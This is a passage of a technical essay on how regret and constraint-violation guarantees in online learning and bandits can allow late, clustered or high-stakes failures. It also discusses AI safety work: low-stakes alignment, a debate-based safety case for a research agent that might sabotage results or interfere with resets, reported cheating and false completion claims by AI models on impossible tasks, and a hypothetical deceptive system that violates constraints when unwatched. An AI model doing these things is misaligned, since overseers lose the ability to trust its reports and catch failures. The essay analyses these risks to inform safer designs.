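| Full violations in the last 1,000 rounds | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | holds |

The perfect squares are a special case of a general theorem about reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeatedly acts in an unknown environment and improves from the rewards. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) studies tasks divided into episodes. In each episode the learner follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Its error is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of its own, and regret is the sum of these errors. Like violations, the errors are never negative, so the same arithmetic applies.

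Part (c) of their Theorem 2 covers any regret bound that tends to infinity with the number of episodes T, however slowly. For each such bound, some algorithm satisfies it on some task and still makes infinitely many errors larger than ε, for every sufficiently small ε. This is true even when the bound holds for all T at once with high probability. So no such bound, on its own, implies a finite limit on the number of errors.

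The proof in the appendix constructs an algorithm for a task that has a suboptimal policy with gap ε. Let L(k) be a non-decreasing function that stays below the regret bound and tends to infinity. The algorithm plays the suboptimal policy in episodes where L(k)/ε passes a whole number, and the optimal policy in all others. By episode T it has made at most L(T)/ε errors of size ε, so its regret is at most L(T). Since L(k) tends to infinity, L(k)/ε passes infinitely many whole numbers, and the algorithm makes infinitely many errors.

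If L(k) = √k and ε = 1, the errors fall exactly on the perfect squares. If the allowance L(k) grows more slowly, the errors are further apart but don't have to stop. With L(k) = log k, they come in episodes 3, 8, 21, 55, 149 and so on, with 13 in the first million. With L(k) = log log k, the allowance reaches 1 in episode 16, 2 in episode 1,619 and 3 only after about 528 million episodes. It will still reach 4 eventually, and full-size errors are forced to stop only if the bound is constant.

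The algorithm in this proof is contrived, since it is given the optimal policy and deviates from it on purpose. But Dann and colleagues also prove that for some problems, a learner can't keep regret low without making errors forever. Their example has two options with random payoffs. The first option is slightly better in one version of the problem, and the second is slightly better in the other. If the learner might stop trying the second option after N attempts in the first version, it might also stop in the other version, because a finite number of payoffs can't distinguish the two with certainty. It would then choose the worse option forever, and its expected regret would grow linearly. To keep expected regret sublinear in both versions, it has to keep trying each option, and each trial of the worse one is an error.

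In constrained online convex optimization, the learner sees the whole constraint function after each round, so it can learn where the constraint lies without violating it. Violations persist for other reasons, such as constraints that keep tightening or a low weight on the constraint.

Dann and colleagues use drug treatment to show why the difference matters. A regret bound doesn't distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects, and a system with optimal regret could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment. They propose a stronger guarantee, uniform-PAC, which with high probability limits the number of errors of every size at once.

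### Trial periods

An early cluster of violations does little harm if it falls within a supervised trial. A technician could run the new oven with scrap material for its first day and stand by to switch it off. A bound of √T over a million minutes allows 1,000 minutes of overheating. If they all came during that first day, they would waste some scrap and electricity.

However, the violations need not come during the trial. After a clean trial of 1,000 minutes, the bound still allows all 1,000 full violations in the two years that follow. If the oven instead commits 1,000 full violations during the trial, a horizon-tuned bound allows no more, so the oven must comply until the end of the horizon. The bound therefore guarantees better behavior after the bad trial than after the clean one. An anytime bound guarantees less even after a bad trial, because its ceiling keeps rising. A learner that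 has used its full allowance of 100 by round 10,000 can commit another 900 full violations by round one million.

A trial also protects only against what happens during it. The oven that settled at full power with a background of 30 degrees would have passed a trial of any length before the jump to 80. A restart can bring the early cluster back after the technician has left. Each new copy of a controller that learns from scratch also has its own early cluster. If a manufacturer tests one oven and then installs 1,000 others untrained, the √T bound allows a total of a million minutes of full violation during the customers' first day of use.

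Some systems have no equivalent of scrap material, on which early violations would be harmless. If a hospital lets an algorithm learn which treatment to give, an early cluster of violations harms the first patients, and lower error rates later do not help them.

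## Can the violations fall on the rounds that matter most?

When the oven reaches 130 °C, cumulative violation rises by 50 degrees regardless of the load. That temperature ruins a load of ceramic tiles, but it can start a fire if the load is coated with flammable solvent.

To account for the difference, let the stake w_t be the harm that one unit of violation causes in round t. The total harm over T rounds is

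H = w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + … + w_T·v_T.

The √T bound limits this sum with every stake set to 1. When stakes differ, moving some violation to a round with a higher stake increases the harm without changing the cumulative violation. The worst case therefore has a full violation of V in each of the C√T/V rounds with the largest stakes, and the harm is V times the sum of those stakes.

### A million rounds, a thousand of them critical

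Suppose C and V are both 1, and 1,000 of a million rounds are critical, with a stake of 1,000 each. The other rounds have a stake of 1 each. The bound allows 1,000 full violations. If they all fall on ordinary rounds, the harm is 1,000. If they fall at random, about one of them hits a critical round, and the expected harm is 1,999. If they all fall on critical rounds, the harm is 1,000,000.

The learner complies in 99.9% of rounds in all three cases, but in the last one it fails in every critical round.

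The harm also has an exact decomposition:

H = w̄ · S_T + T · cov(w, v).

Here w̄ is the average stake, S_T is the cumulative violation, and cov(w, v) is the covariance of stakes and violations, which is positive if large violations tend to fall in high-stakes rounds. The √T bound limits only the first term, which is 1,999 wherever the 1,000 violations fall. The second term is −999 if they all fall on ordinary rounds and 998,001 if they all fall on critical ones.

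Random checks would probably not reveal the difference. A random sample of 1,000 rounds contains one violation on average in either case, and it has a 37% chance of containing no critical round. Ten tests under critical conditions would be far more informative, because the learner would fail all ten in the worst case and most likely none if its violations were random. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly criticizes AI benchmarks for rewarding better averages, which lets a system score very well despite a handful of extreme errors. It recommends stress tests in extreme conditions and deliberate searches for rare failures.

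A longer horizon helps only slowly. If one round in 1,000 is critical, the number of critical rounds grows in proportion to T, while the number of full violations the bound allows grows with √T. The two are equal at a million rounds. At 100 million rounds, the bound allows 10,000 full violations, enough for a tenth of the critical rounds. If a fraction p of all rounds is critical, the bound allows full violations in all of them until the horizon exceeds (C/(pV))². This threshold rises as critical rounds become rarer. For one critical round in 100,000, it is 10 billion rounds, or about 19,000 years for the oven.

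The learner could also use w_t·g_t as its constraint function, so that cumulative violation measures harm. The new function is still convex but can be 1,000 times as steep, which makes the constant in the bound 1,000 times as large. The bound on harm is then 1,000√T, again 1,000,000. A bound that depends on the slopes the learner encounters, like the variant that Sarkar and Sinha describe, could be tighter. If it grows with the square root of the sum of squared slopes, it would limit harm to about 31,600, before constants and logarithms. Someone would still have to assign a numerical stake to every round.

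### Why violations and high stakes coincide

The adversary in the theorems sees each decision before acting, so it can force a violation in any round it chooses. If it knows which rounds matter most, it will choose one of those. For an oven, the adversary is only a way of describing the worst case, but a system that screens bank transfers has real opponents, who can watch what it lets through and save their best attempts for the largest sums.

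Violations can also fall on high-stakes rounds without an opponent, because dangerous situations are often rare and the learner has little data on them. Suppose the oven learns separately for solvent-coated loads, which account for the 1,000 critical minutes, and for all other loads. If each kind has its own bound of √n violations over its n rounds, the permitted failure rate is 1/√n, which is 0.1% for the ordinary loads and 3.2% for the solvent-coated ones. If the 1,000 violations are split in proportion to the two bounds, about 31 fall on critical rounds, and the harm is about 31,600, or 16 times the expected harm of random placement.

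Trial and error can make this worse. In the drug-treatment example of Dann and colleagues, a regret bound doesn't stop the learner from trying the worse treatment on the sickest patients. Stronger guarantees that count errors don't necessarily help either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with a uniform-PAC guarantee can still make a very bad decision in some late round. Their example is a clinical trial, where patients should receive better treatments as data accumulate.

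A change in conditions can raise the stakes and make the learner's experience obsolete at the same time. Suppose the oven is running safely at full power when its extractor fan fails. The background temperature jumps from 30 to 80 degrees, and solvent vapor builds up, so overheating can now cause an explosion. A technician takes 1,000 minutes to arrive, but the horizon-tuned controller needs at least 30,400 minutes to react to such a jump, so it stays at full power the whole time. All 1,000 minutes are full violations in critical rounds, the worst harm that the bound allows.

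Stakes can also rise gradually, for instance because people give more responsibility to a system with a good record. If the violation in round t is 1/(2√t) and the stake is √t, the harm is 0.5 in every round, even though the average violation tends to zero.

Finally, how a system learns can concentrate its errors where they are hardest to correct. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that research alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. They argue that training these agents on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents do not intend to deceive.

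Bowkis and colleagues also observe that errors seem to be more common on harder tasks. They cite developers' reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These figures concern difficulty rather than stakes, so they are relevant to harm only to the extent that important decisions are also hard. A system that deliberately concealed its aims could match its violations to the stakes much more closely, by complying whenever someone would catch a violation in time and violating the constraint when it could do the most damage.

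Even a moderate association between violations and critical rounds greatly increases the expected harm. If a critical round is ten times as likely as an ordinary round to have a violation, about ten of the 1,000 violations fall on critical rounds, and the expected harm is about 10,900.

| Where the 1,000 full violations fall | Critical rounds violated | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounds only | 0 | 1,000 |
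| At random | about 1 | about 2,000 |
| Critical rounds ten times as likely | about 10 | about 10,900 |
| Each kind of load learned separately | about 31 | about 31,600 |
| Critical rounds only | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

### The low-stakes argument

A bound on the average violation rate is enough if no small group of decisions can do much harm. Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, proposes that alignment researchers work on this case first. He considers an AI system that its developers keep retraining on new data. When conditions change, the system may behave badly until retraining corrects it, but the total harm is small because each decision matters little. He assumes that AI systems cannot corrupt the training process or seize resources before the retraining takes effect.

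Christiano also states the goal formally. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system produces output y in round t and behaves as intended in all later rounds. Let ρ be the largest possible difference in U_t between two outputs, and let k be the latency, meaning the number of rounds before the system can learn from a decision. The goal is for total utility to be within O(ρk√T) of what a system that always behaved as intended would achieve.

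To see where the √T comes from, let y_t be the system's actual output and y*_t the output of the target system, which behaves as intended. Once the system has produced y_t, the best it can do is behave as intended from round t+1 on, so U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) equals U_t(y_t). The total loss of utility is therefore the sum of the per-round losses U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t). If the training loss is convex and the target system is fixed, gradient descent keeps this sum within the required limit. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, Christiano offers only a heuristic argument.

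Because ρ includes the stakes, this bound limits harm directly, which a bound on cumulative violation does not do. In the million-round example, a full violation in every round would cause a total loss of 1,999,000. The worst single decision causes a loss of 1,000, so ρ is 1,000. With a latency of one round and a hidden constant of 1, the bound allows a loss of 1,000,000, about half of everything at stake.

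Christiano notes that the bound is meaningful only if ρk is small relative to the total value at stake. More precisely, ρk must be small relative to that total divided by √T, because the bound multiplies ρk by √T. In the example, ρk is only 0.05% of the total, but √T is 1,000, so the bound is half the total. If every stake were 1, the bound would allow a loss of 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1%.

Latency matters as much as the stakes. If the oven's controller learned from its data only once a day, k would be 1,440. Even with every stake equal to 1, the formula would then allow a loss of 1.44 million over a million rounds, which is more than the total at stake.

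Christiano expects the gap to become small relative to the total if the system runs long enough. With one critical round in 1,000 and a latency of one round, the gap can be at most 500/√T of the total after T rounds. That limit falls to 1% after about 2.5 billion rounds, or roughly 4,750 years for the oven.

The argument also assumes that training rewards the right behavior. Christiano warns that a low-stakes world could still deteriorate through many small changes that people don't understand. Similarly, an oven whose thermometer reads 5 degrees low could run slightly too hot every minute while its records showed perfect compliance.

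A reader commenting later on *Low stakes alignment* claims that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, and that accounts of AI risk now rely more on a deceptive system that changes the world abruptly and irreversibly. If that is right, most of the remaining risk lies where a bound on the average gives little protection. But Bowkis and colleagues see minimal progress on training agents for tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, and that problem remains even when the stakes are low.

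### A safety case that tolerates some errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes argument to a specific deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given context. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking data. Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a simulated human judge picks a winner, which receives a reward. This is meant to make honesty the best strategy, because each system gains by exposing the other's false claims.

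The agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends back a research paper. The developers reset the data center before the next run. The safety case has four claims: training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies; the agent then errs in only a small fraction of cases; continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε; and an agent with this error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

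Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the judge's decisions fail, so they treat every error as if a hostile and highly competent agent had chosen it. The error rate is tolerable if the agent would need Z bad actions to sabotage the research and cannot take that many in one run.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, ε is 0.1%, and Z is 10. The agent makes one error per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about 1 in 9 million. But the same average allows 1,000 errors over 1,000 runs, and if the agent makes ten errors in each of 100 runs, it could sabotage a tenth of its papers. The safety case therefore needs the limit on errors to hold within each run, not just on average over many runs.

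In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues give a continuous version of their claim, a regret bound of O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The first term is Christiano's. The second comes from the fraction of errors, ε′, that remains after training, and it grows in proportion to T. With a latency of one round and an ε′ of 0.1%, the second term overtakes the first after a million rounds. The bound on average harm never falls below ρε′, however long the system runs, because more rounds help the learner adapt but do not correct mistakes that the judge keeps making.

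The sketch adds protection where the stakes are highest. Before anyone uses a paper, a separate checker model debates it several times, and the paper must pass every debate. If a single debate misses a false paper 10% of the time, three independent debates would all miss it 0.1% of the time. But if all three have the same blind spot, they would still miss it 10% of the time.

In the comments on the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, one reader doubts that the deployment is low-stakes, because they expect the AI systems to persuade people to let them out. One of the authors replies that the low-stakes claim is the weakest part of the argument, and that the sketch does not emphasize enough that the safeguards might fail. The author still expects a period in which other controls can keep the safeguards in place while debate catches subtler sabotage.

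Another commenter questions the error rate itself. During training, a model could avoid strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. The sketch relies on a way to rule this out, and the commenter thinks a general solution would be almost as hard as alignment. Without one, errors could be rare in training and common in deployment.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues, from the perspective of safety-critical industries, that alignment safety cases tend to justify a finished system at deployment and give too little attention to reducing specific hazards throughout its life. Analyzing specific hazards would involve looking for critical rounds directly, whereas a limit on the overall error rate does not identify them.

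Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails in high-stakes contexts, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be low-stakes. They suggest generating many candidate actions and training the system on them before it acts. They also hope that human judges make fewer mistakes about severe errors than about minor ones, so that the errors that remain do little harm. If so, the covariance of stakes and violations would be negative. A year later, three of the four, writing with Bowkis, argued that the remaining errors would be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The two views are compatible if severe errors are easy to notice, but in alignment research a subtle error could have severe consequences.

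### When an average does limit harm

A cap on the harm in any one round lowers the worst-case total if it is low enough. The example already has a cap of 1,000, and the worst total is still 1,000,000. Suppose an automatic extinguisher lowers the cap to 10. A violation of 0.01 in a critical round is then enough to reach it. Violations of this size in all 1,000 critical rounds would cause a total harm of 10,000 and use only 10 units of the allowance. The other 990 units could go to full violations in ordinary rounds, bringing the total harm to 10,990. The lower cap reduces the worst case by about 99%, but violations can still occur in every critical round.

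The sum of harms is also a good measure only if the system recovers between rounds. Suppose the first violation comes in round 1,000 and destroys the oven. The controller has complied in 99.9% of rounds up to that point, but if a minute of production is worth 1, the owner loses 999,000, nearly as much as from 1,000 critical failures. Recovery keeps one failure from affecting later rounds, but it does not reduce the harm from each failure. If a technician repaired the oven after each of 1,000 critical failures, the total harm would still be 1,000,000.

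In the debate sketch, resetting the data center provides this recovery. Without it, an agent that makes one error per run could accumulate the ten it needs in about ten runs, or five days. Buhl and colleagues note that an agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying system. A reset also cannot undo decisions people have already based on a false paper. Bowkis and colleagues are particularly concerned about this in alignment research, where an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone discovers the mistake.

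If the stakes are unrelated to the violations, the expected harm is the average stake times the cumulative violation. In the example, this is about 2,000, against a worst case of 1,000,000. The √T bound is no evidence that the two are unrelated, so an operator needs separate evidence, such as tests in critical conditions. If critical rounds were ten times as likely as ordinary ones to have violations, about 1% of them would have one, and 300 such tests would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

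Even then, the average limits only the expected harm. Suppose a single round with a stake of a million replaces the thousand critical rounds, and the other 999,999 rounds have a stake of 1. If 1,000 violations fall at random, the expected harm is still about 2,000. But in 999 of 1,000 runs, no violation falls on the critical round and the harm is 1,000, while in the remaining run it is about 1,001,000.

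## Can the violations be concentrated in a few unlucky runs?

If the learner or its environment behaves randomly, total violation varies from run to run, and many theorems limit only its mean or its size in most runs. The 2024 theorem of Sinha and Vaze holds for every sequence of functions, so it limits total violation in every run.

### Bounds in expectation

Let C and V both equal 1. Suppose the learner violates the constraint fully in every round of one run in √T, and never in the others. The expected total violation is (1/√T) · T = √T, exactly what the bound allows. With a million rounds per run, one run in 1,000 violates the constraint a million times and the other 999 never do. If each run is a different oven, a manufacturer that tracks only the average would see 1,000 violations per oven, the same as if every oven had violated the constraint 1,000 times.

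By Markov's inequality, the probability that total violation reaches x is at most √T/x, so at most one run in 1,000 can fail in every round, and at most one in 100 can fail in a tenth of the rounds. With the oven's constants, C = 10 and V = 50, at most one run in 5,000 can fail in every round. Over 100 million rounds with C = V = 1, the limit falls to one in 10,000, but a run that fails in every round does so for 100 times as long.

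An anytime bound in expectation allows the same pattern, because the expected violation after t ≤ T rounds is t/√T, which is at most √t. If there is no final round, no fixed share of copies can fail forever, but copies can recover at different times. Suppose each copy fails in every round until it recovers, and a share 1/(2√t) is still failing in round t. The average violation in each round then declines smoothly across copies, even though each copy stops failing all at once. After a million rounds, one copy in 2,000 has failed in every round so far.

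### High-probability bounds

A high-probability bound sets no limit on violation in the excluded runs, which have a total probability of δ. With δ = 0.01, an operator who deploys 10,000 copies should expect about 100 of them to have no guarantee. If those copies fail in every one of their million rounds, they produce 100 million full violations, while the other 9,900 copies together produce at most 9.9 million.

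The expected violation can therefore be as large as √T + δT, which grows linearly in T. Part (d) of Theorem 2 by Dann and colleagues proves a similar result for regret in reinforcement learning. For any regret bound that holds for all T at once with probability 1 − δ (a uniform high-probability bound), some algorithm satisfies the bound on some task and still has linear expected regret. The proof uses an algorithm that, with probability δ, always follows a policy with error ε, and otherwise always follows the optimal policy. Its expected regret is δεT, or 10,000 after a million episodes if δ = 0.01 and ε = 1.

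A designer who knows the horizon can set δ to at most 1/√T, so that the excluded runs add at most √T to the expected total. A small δ can leave the bound for the remaining runs only modestly higher. In a bandit problem, for example, a learner repeatedly chooses among K options with unknown random payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, quote a standard regret bound of order √(KT ln(T/δ)) for this problem. At a million rounds, lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million raises this bound by only 22%. The chance that any of 10,000 copies of the learner falls outside its guarantee is then at most 1%, even if the copies do not fail independently.

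However, the standard algorithm needs δ as an input, and its guarantee holds only for that value. A bound for δ = 0.01 does not limit the number of violations in the worst 1% of runs. A bound in expectation limits them only loosely. For δ = 0.01 and a million rounds, Markov's inequality gives √T/δ = 100,000 violations.

### A conflict between the two kinds of guarantee

No learner can guarantee both sublinear expected regret for every T and, with high probability, a finite limit on its number of large errors (Theorem 1 of Dann and colleagues). This is because a learner that might stop testing an option that looks worse might also stop when that option is actually better.

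The proof limits how rare this mistake can be, using two versions of a bandit problem with two options that pay either 0 or 1. The first option pays 1 with probability 1/2 + α/2 in both versions. The second pays 1 with probability 1/2 in version A, where it is worse, and 1/2 + α in version B, where it is better. Suppose that in version A, with probability β, the learner tries the second option at most N times. Each payoff from that option is at least 1 − 2α times as likely in version B as in version A. In version B, the learner therefore also stops after at most N tries with probability at least β(1 − 2α)^N. It then plays the worse option in all other rounds, so its expected regret is at least

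(T − N) · β(1 − 2α)^N · α/2.

With α = 0.1, β = 0.99 and N = 20, at least 1.1% of runs in version B get stuck. The resulting expected regret is about 570 after a million rounds, which a √T bound would still allow. After 100 million rounds it is about 57,000, well above √T = 10,000.

A designer without a fixed horizon therefore has to choose whether the learner keeps testing the option that looks worse. If it does, every copy makes occasional errors. If it stops, most copies become error-free, but a few may err forever. Liu and colleagues note that their uniform last-iterate guarantee, which limits the error in each round with high probability, conflicts with sublinear expected regret in the same way.

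### How likely is a very bad run?

Some bandit algorithms achieve the lowest possible growth rate of expected regret on each fixed problem, which is proportional to log T. Their rare bad runs are very bad. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that for many continuous payoff distributions, including the Gaussian, the regret R(T) of such an algorithm satisfies

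P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between a small power of T and a constant fraction of T. The approximation is on a logarithmic scale, so the actual probability can differ by factors such as log T. In a million rounds, roughly one run in 1,000 has regret above 1,000, and roughly one in a million loses a constant fraction of everything it could lose. With Gaussian payoffs, regret in a typical run is of order log T and varies by only about √(log T). But the rare bad runs make the mean square of the regret grow almost as fast as T, which brings the standard deviation close to order √T.

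These bad runs start when the best option's first few payoffs are low. The learner then underestimates that option and rarely tries it again, so the mistake lasts. About log T unlucky payoffs are enough, and their probability falls only as a power of T. Overestimating a worse option for the whole run would require a number of lucky payoffs proportional to T, which is exponentially unlikely.

An oven could have the same problem. Suppose its controller chooses between two heating programs, one that stays within the limit and one that always exceeds it by 5 degrees. Regret is then proportional to cumulative violation. The controller tends to run the program with the lower average reading, but its thermometer is noisy and measures only the program that is running. If the thermometer reads too high a few times under the safe program, the controller could run the unsafe one almost all the time.

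The result depends on correct assumptions about the noise. Fan and Glynn show that, for a standard algorithm with two options and Gaussian payoffs, the probability of choosing the worse option more than x times becomes roughly x^(−σ²/σ₀²) when the algorithm assumes a variance of σ² and the true variance is σ₀². If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the chance of choosing the worse option in 90% of rounds is about 1/√T, or one run in 1,000 over a million rounds. This is close to the contrived example of a bound in expectation, but it comes from a standard algorithm with a wrong parameter. Correlation between successive payoffs has a similar effect, and a correlation of 1/3 makes the tail at least this heavy even when the assumed variance is right.

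If the algorithm explores 1 + b times as much, the probability of a bad run falls to about x^(−(1+b)) or less, and expected regret grows by a factor of 1 + b. With b = 1, the algorithm also keeps logarithmic expected regret when the true variance is up to twice the assumed one.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues go further and make very bad runs exponentially unlikely. They start from an algorithm that keeps a confidence interval for the mean payoff of each option and drops an option once its interval lies entirely below another's. After n tries of an option, the standard interval extends σ√(η ln T / n) on either side of the estimate, where η is a tuning parameter. They widen it by a factor of √(T/n), to σ√(ηT ln T)/n. In roughly the first √T rounds, the intervals are so wide that the algorithm keeps trying both options whatever the payoffs, so it cannot drop the better one because of a few unlucky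 payoffs.

With two options, σ = 1 and η = 4, their theorem puts the probability of regret above 500,000 in a million rounds below 10^(−90). In exchange, regret in a typical run is much higher. If the mean payoffs differ by 0.5, the intervals separate only after about 29,700 tries of the worse option, which add about 14,900 to the regret. An algorithm with logarithmic regret would typically have a regret of about 55.

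| Algorithm, two options with Gaussian payoffs | Expected regret | Probability of regret above x |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected regret, correct variance | order log T | about 1/x |
| Same, true variance twice the assumed one | almost √T or more | about 1/√x |
| Twice the exploration, correct variance | order log T, doubled | about 1/x² |
| Wider intervals | at most order √(T ln T) | about exp(−x/√T) for large x, ignoring constants |

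Intermediate choices exist. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, consider algorithms whose expected regret is of order T^α in the worst case and T^β on any fixed problem. If the algorithm knows the horizon, the smallest achievable worst-case probability of regret above x is, apart from constants and logarithms in the exponent,

exp(−min(x/T^(1−α), T^β)).

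With α = 1/2 and β = 1/4, expected regret on a fixed problem over a million rounds is of order 32, and the probability of losing a constant fraction of the maximum is about e^(−32), or one in 80 trillion. If the horizon is unknown, the best exponent on a fixed problem is x^β instead of T^β. For β = 1/2 and x = T^(3/4), again over a million rounds, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 178.

These theorems concern regret in bandit problems and do not automatically extend to constraint violation. If the learner sees the whole constraint function after each round, it still gets information about the other decisions after early bad luck with one. The risk is greater when a controller learns about safety only from noisy results of its own choices, as in the example with two heating programs.

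### Copies that fail together

A guarantee for one run does not determine how failures are distributed across copies. If the guarantee fails with probability δ = 0.01 for each of 10,000 copies, the expected number of failures is 100, whether or not the copies fail independently. If they do, the number is between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time. If one shared event decides the outcome for all of them, there is a 99% chance that no copy fails and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do.

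Copies of one learner have the same code and often the same initial data, so they have the same faults. Suppose a manufacturer underestimates the thermometer noise in its ovens by half. By Fan and Glynn's rough formulas, the chance that an oven uses the unsafe program in most of its million rounds rises from about one in a million to one in 1,000. Among 10,000 ovens, the expected number of such failures rises from 0.01 to 10. A heat wave or a bad batch of thermometers could also affect many ovens at once.

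Dependence also makes trials less informative. If each copy has a 1% chance of failing and copies fail independently, a trial of 100 copies has a 63% chance of at least one failure. If all copies fail or succeed together, the chance is still 1%, however many copies the manufacturer tests under the same conditions.

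## How do actual algorithms spread their violations over time?

In 2018, Yuan and Lamperski ran three gradient methods on the same small problem and plotted their decisions. One method swung back and forth across the constraint boundary, one stayed outside it most of the time, and one followed the boundary closely. All three had the same published rates, √T for regret and T^(3/4) for violation, but only the third method's violation bound didn't let strictly feasible rounds cancel out violations.

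### Gradient methods

The learner in this experiment picks a point in the plane, and the constraint |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 describes a diamond. Each loss is linear, with a slope of 1 in a random direction. On average, the loss increases slightly with the first coordinate, so the best fixed decision is the corner at (−1, 0). The plotted paths come from a run of 8,000 rounds. The totals are averages over ten random sequences, with horizons of up to 20,000 rounds.

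All three methods project the decision onto a ball around the diamond, not onto the diamond itself. To discourage violations, they add to the loss a penalty equal to the constraint function times a multiplier λ. They differ in how they set λ.

In the 2012 method of Mahdavi and colleagues, λ rises after each violation and falls after each round that satisfies the constraint with slack. Because λ also depends on past violations, it is still high when the decision returns to the boundary from outside, and it pushes the decision well into the diamond. There λ falls until the loss pushes the decision out again. The decision oscillated widely. Its cumulative violation was very high, but its soft sum was very small because the rounds inside the diamond offset those outside.

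The second method, from Jenatton and colleagues (2016), uses separate step sizes for the decision and for λ. Its path stayed close to the outer ball and violated the constraint most of the time. If the ball is the smallest that contains the diamond, with radius 1, a point on it can exceed the limit by up to √2 − 1, or about 0.41. These violations lowered the method's regret, because points outside the diamond can have a lower loss than any point inside.

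Yuan and Lamperski's method sets λ in proportion to the current violation only. With their settings and a ball of radius 1, the penalty halves the violation in every round along an edge of the diamond, while the loss adds between 0.5/√T and 0.71/√T. These effects balance when the violation is between 1/√T and 1.41/√T, which is 0.011 to 0.016 for a run of 8,000 rounds. The method therefore breaks the constraint slightly in nearly every round on the edge. If it spent the whole run there, its total violation would be between 89 and 126. The theorem's rate of T^(3/4) is about 850 for the same run, ignoring constants.

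Yuan and Lamperski attribute this close tracking to their bound on the violation in a single round, which is of order T^(−1/6). In the proof, the violation can rise by at most order 1/√T per round while it is below a threshold of order T^(−1/6). Once it passes the threshold, the penalty is at least as strong as the push from the loss, so the violation cannot rise further. For 8,000 rounds, T^(−1/6) is about 0.22, so the bound allows much larger violations than the ones it is meant to explain. The bound also requires a differentiable constraint, which the diamond does not have because of its corners.

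In another of their experiments, the learner had to approximate a stream of random permutation matrices by a matrix whose entries are non-negative and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. The clipped method violated the constraints mostly at the start, and its total violation soon grew very little. That total was still higher than the 2016 method's, so a comparison of final totals would have favored the 2016 method.

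In a third experiment, three power generators had to follow about ten days of real electricity demand, recorded every five minutes, without exceeding an emissions cap. A plot of the violation in each round shows that the earlier methods all broke the cap substantially. The clipped method's violations were much smaller, and its running cost was very close to that of the best fixed schedule.

More recent work has compared algorithms for constraints that change over time. In October 2025, Sarkar and Sinha tested their anytime algorithm on a network with 191 nodes and 1,200 links, built partly from real internet measurements. In each of 1,600 rounds, the learner tried to choose a route with low delay and enough bandwidth. Each link's delay varied randomly by up to 50%, and its bandwidth by up to 20%.

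The anytime algorithm outperformed the horizon-tuned algorithm, both without restarts and with ten restarts in 1,600 rounds. The anytime algorithm's theorem does not explain this result, because its bound is uninformative over such a short run. The test also provides little evidence about late bursts of violations, because conditions only fluctuated around a fixed average.

Cumulative violation can also understate what users of the network would experience. The algorithm chooses a weighted mix of routes, and the network can pick one of them at random each round. Suppose the routes in half of the mix have 6 units more bandwidth than required and the rest have 6 units less. The mix meets the constraint exactly, but the chosen route violates it in about half of the rounds.

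### Projection methods

Other algorithms move the decision directly onto the set that satisfies the constraint, and the timing of their violations depends on which past constraints they keep. CLASP, the January 2026 algorithm of Ferreira and colleagues, takes a gradient step to reduce the loss and then projects onto only the latest constraint. Vaze and Sinha's projection method keeps every constraint seen so far. Ferreira and colleagues present their choice as an advantage because CLASP needs less memory and only one projection per round.

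In the oven example, forgetting past constraints can lead to a large violation. Suppose the background temperature is usually 30 degrees, so that full power is safe, but occasionally jumps to 80 degrees for one minute, when only zero power is safe. After a hot minute, CLASP sets the power to zero. With the step size that balances its two guarantees, and in units where the loss has a slope of 1, it then raises the power by 1/√t per minute and returns to full power after about √t minutes. If the next hot minute comes then, the oven exceeds its limit by the full 50 degrees.

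Near round one million, this cycle takes about 1,000 minutes, or 17 hours. Over a million minutes, the hot minutes could cause about 2,000 full violations, the last after almost two years. When V = 1, the squared violations would sum to about 2√T, which matches the growth rate that CLASP's theorem allows.

The projection method would commit at most one full violation under the same conditions. After the first hot minute, it permits only zero power, so it leaves the heater off for good. This would be a large loss if the hot minute never recurred, but the regret bound does not count it because the benchmark keeps the heater off too.

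In several dimensions, the projection method's total violation still stays below a constant if the permitted sets have simple shapes, such as balls or axis-aligned boxes. To make it grow, an adversary has to cut the set from many directions. Balasundaram and colleagues construct such a sequence in their July 2026 paper. In two dimensions, the set starts as a disk, and the adversary divides the region beyond half the radius into about √T thin rings. It then marks about T^(1/4) points on the outer edge of each ring.

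The learner starts at a marked point, and the following phase repeats:

1. A new constraint cuts off a thin piece of the disk along a straight line that touches the inner edge of the ring. The piece contains the learner's current point but no other marked point. The learner incurs a violation of order 1/√T.
2. The projection moves the learner to the line.
3. The losses push the learner toward the next marked point. This is a distance of order T^(−1/4), and each gradient step covers a distance of order 1/√T, so the move takes about T^(1/4) rounds. The constraint stays the same in the meantime, and the learner does not violate it.

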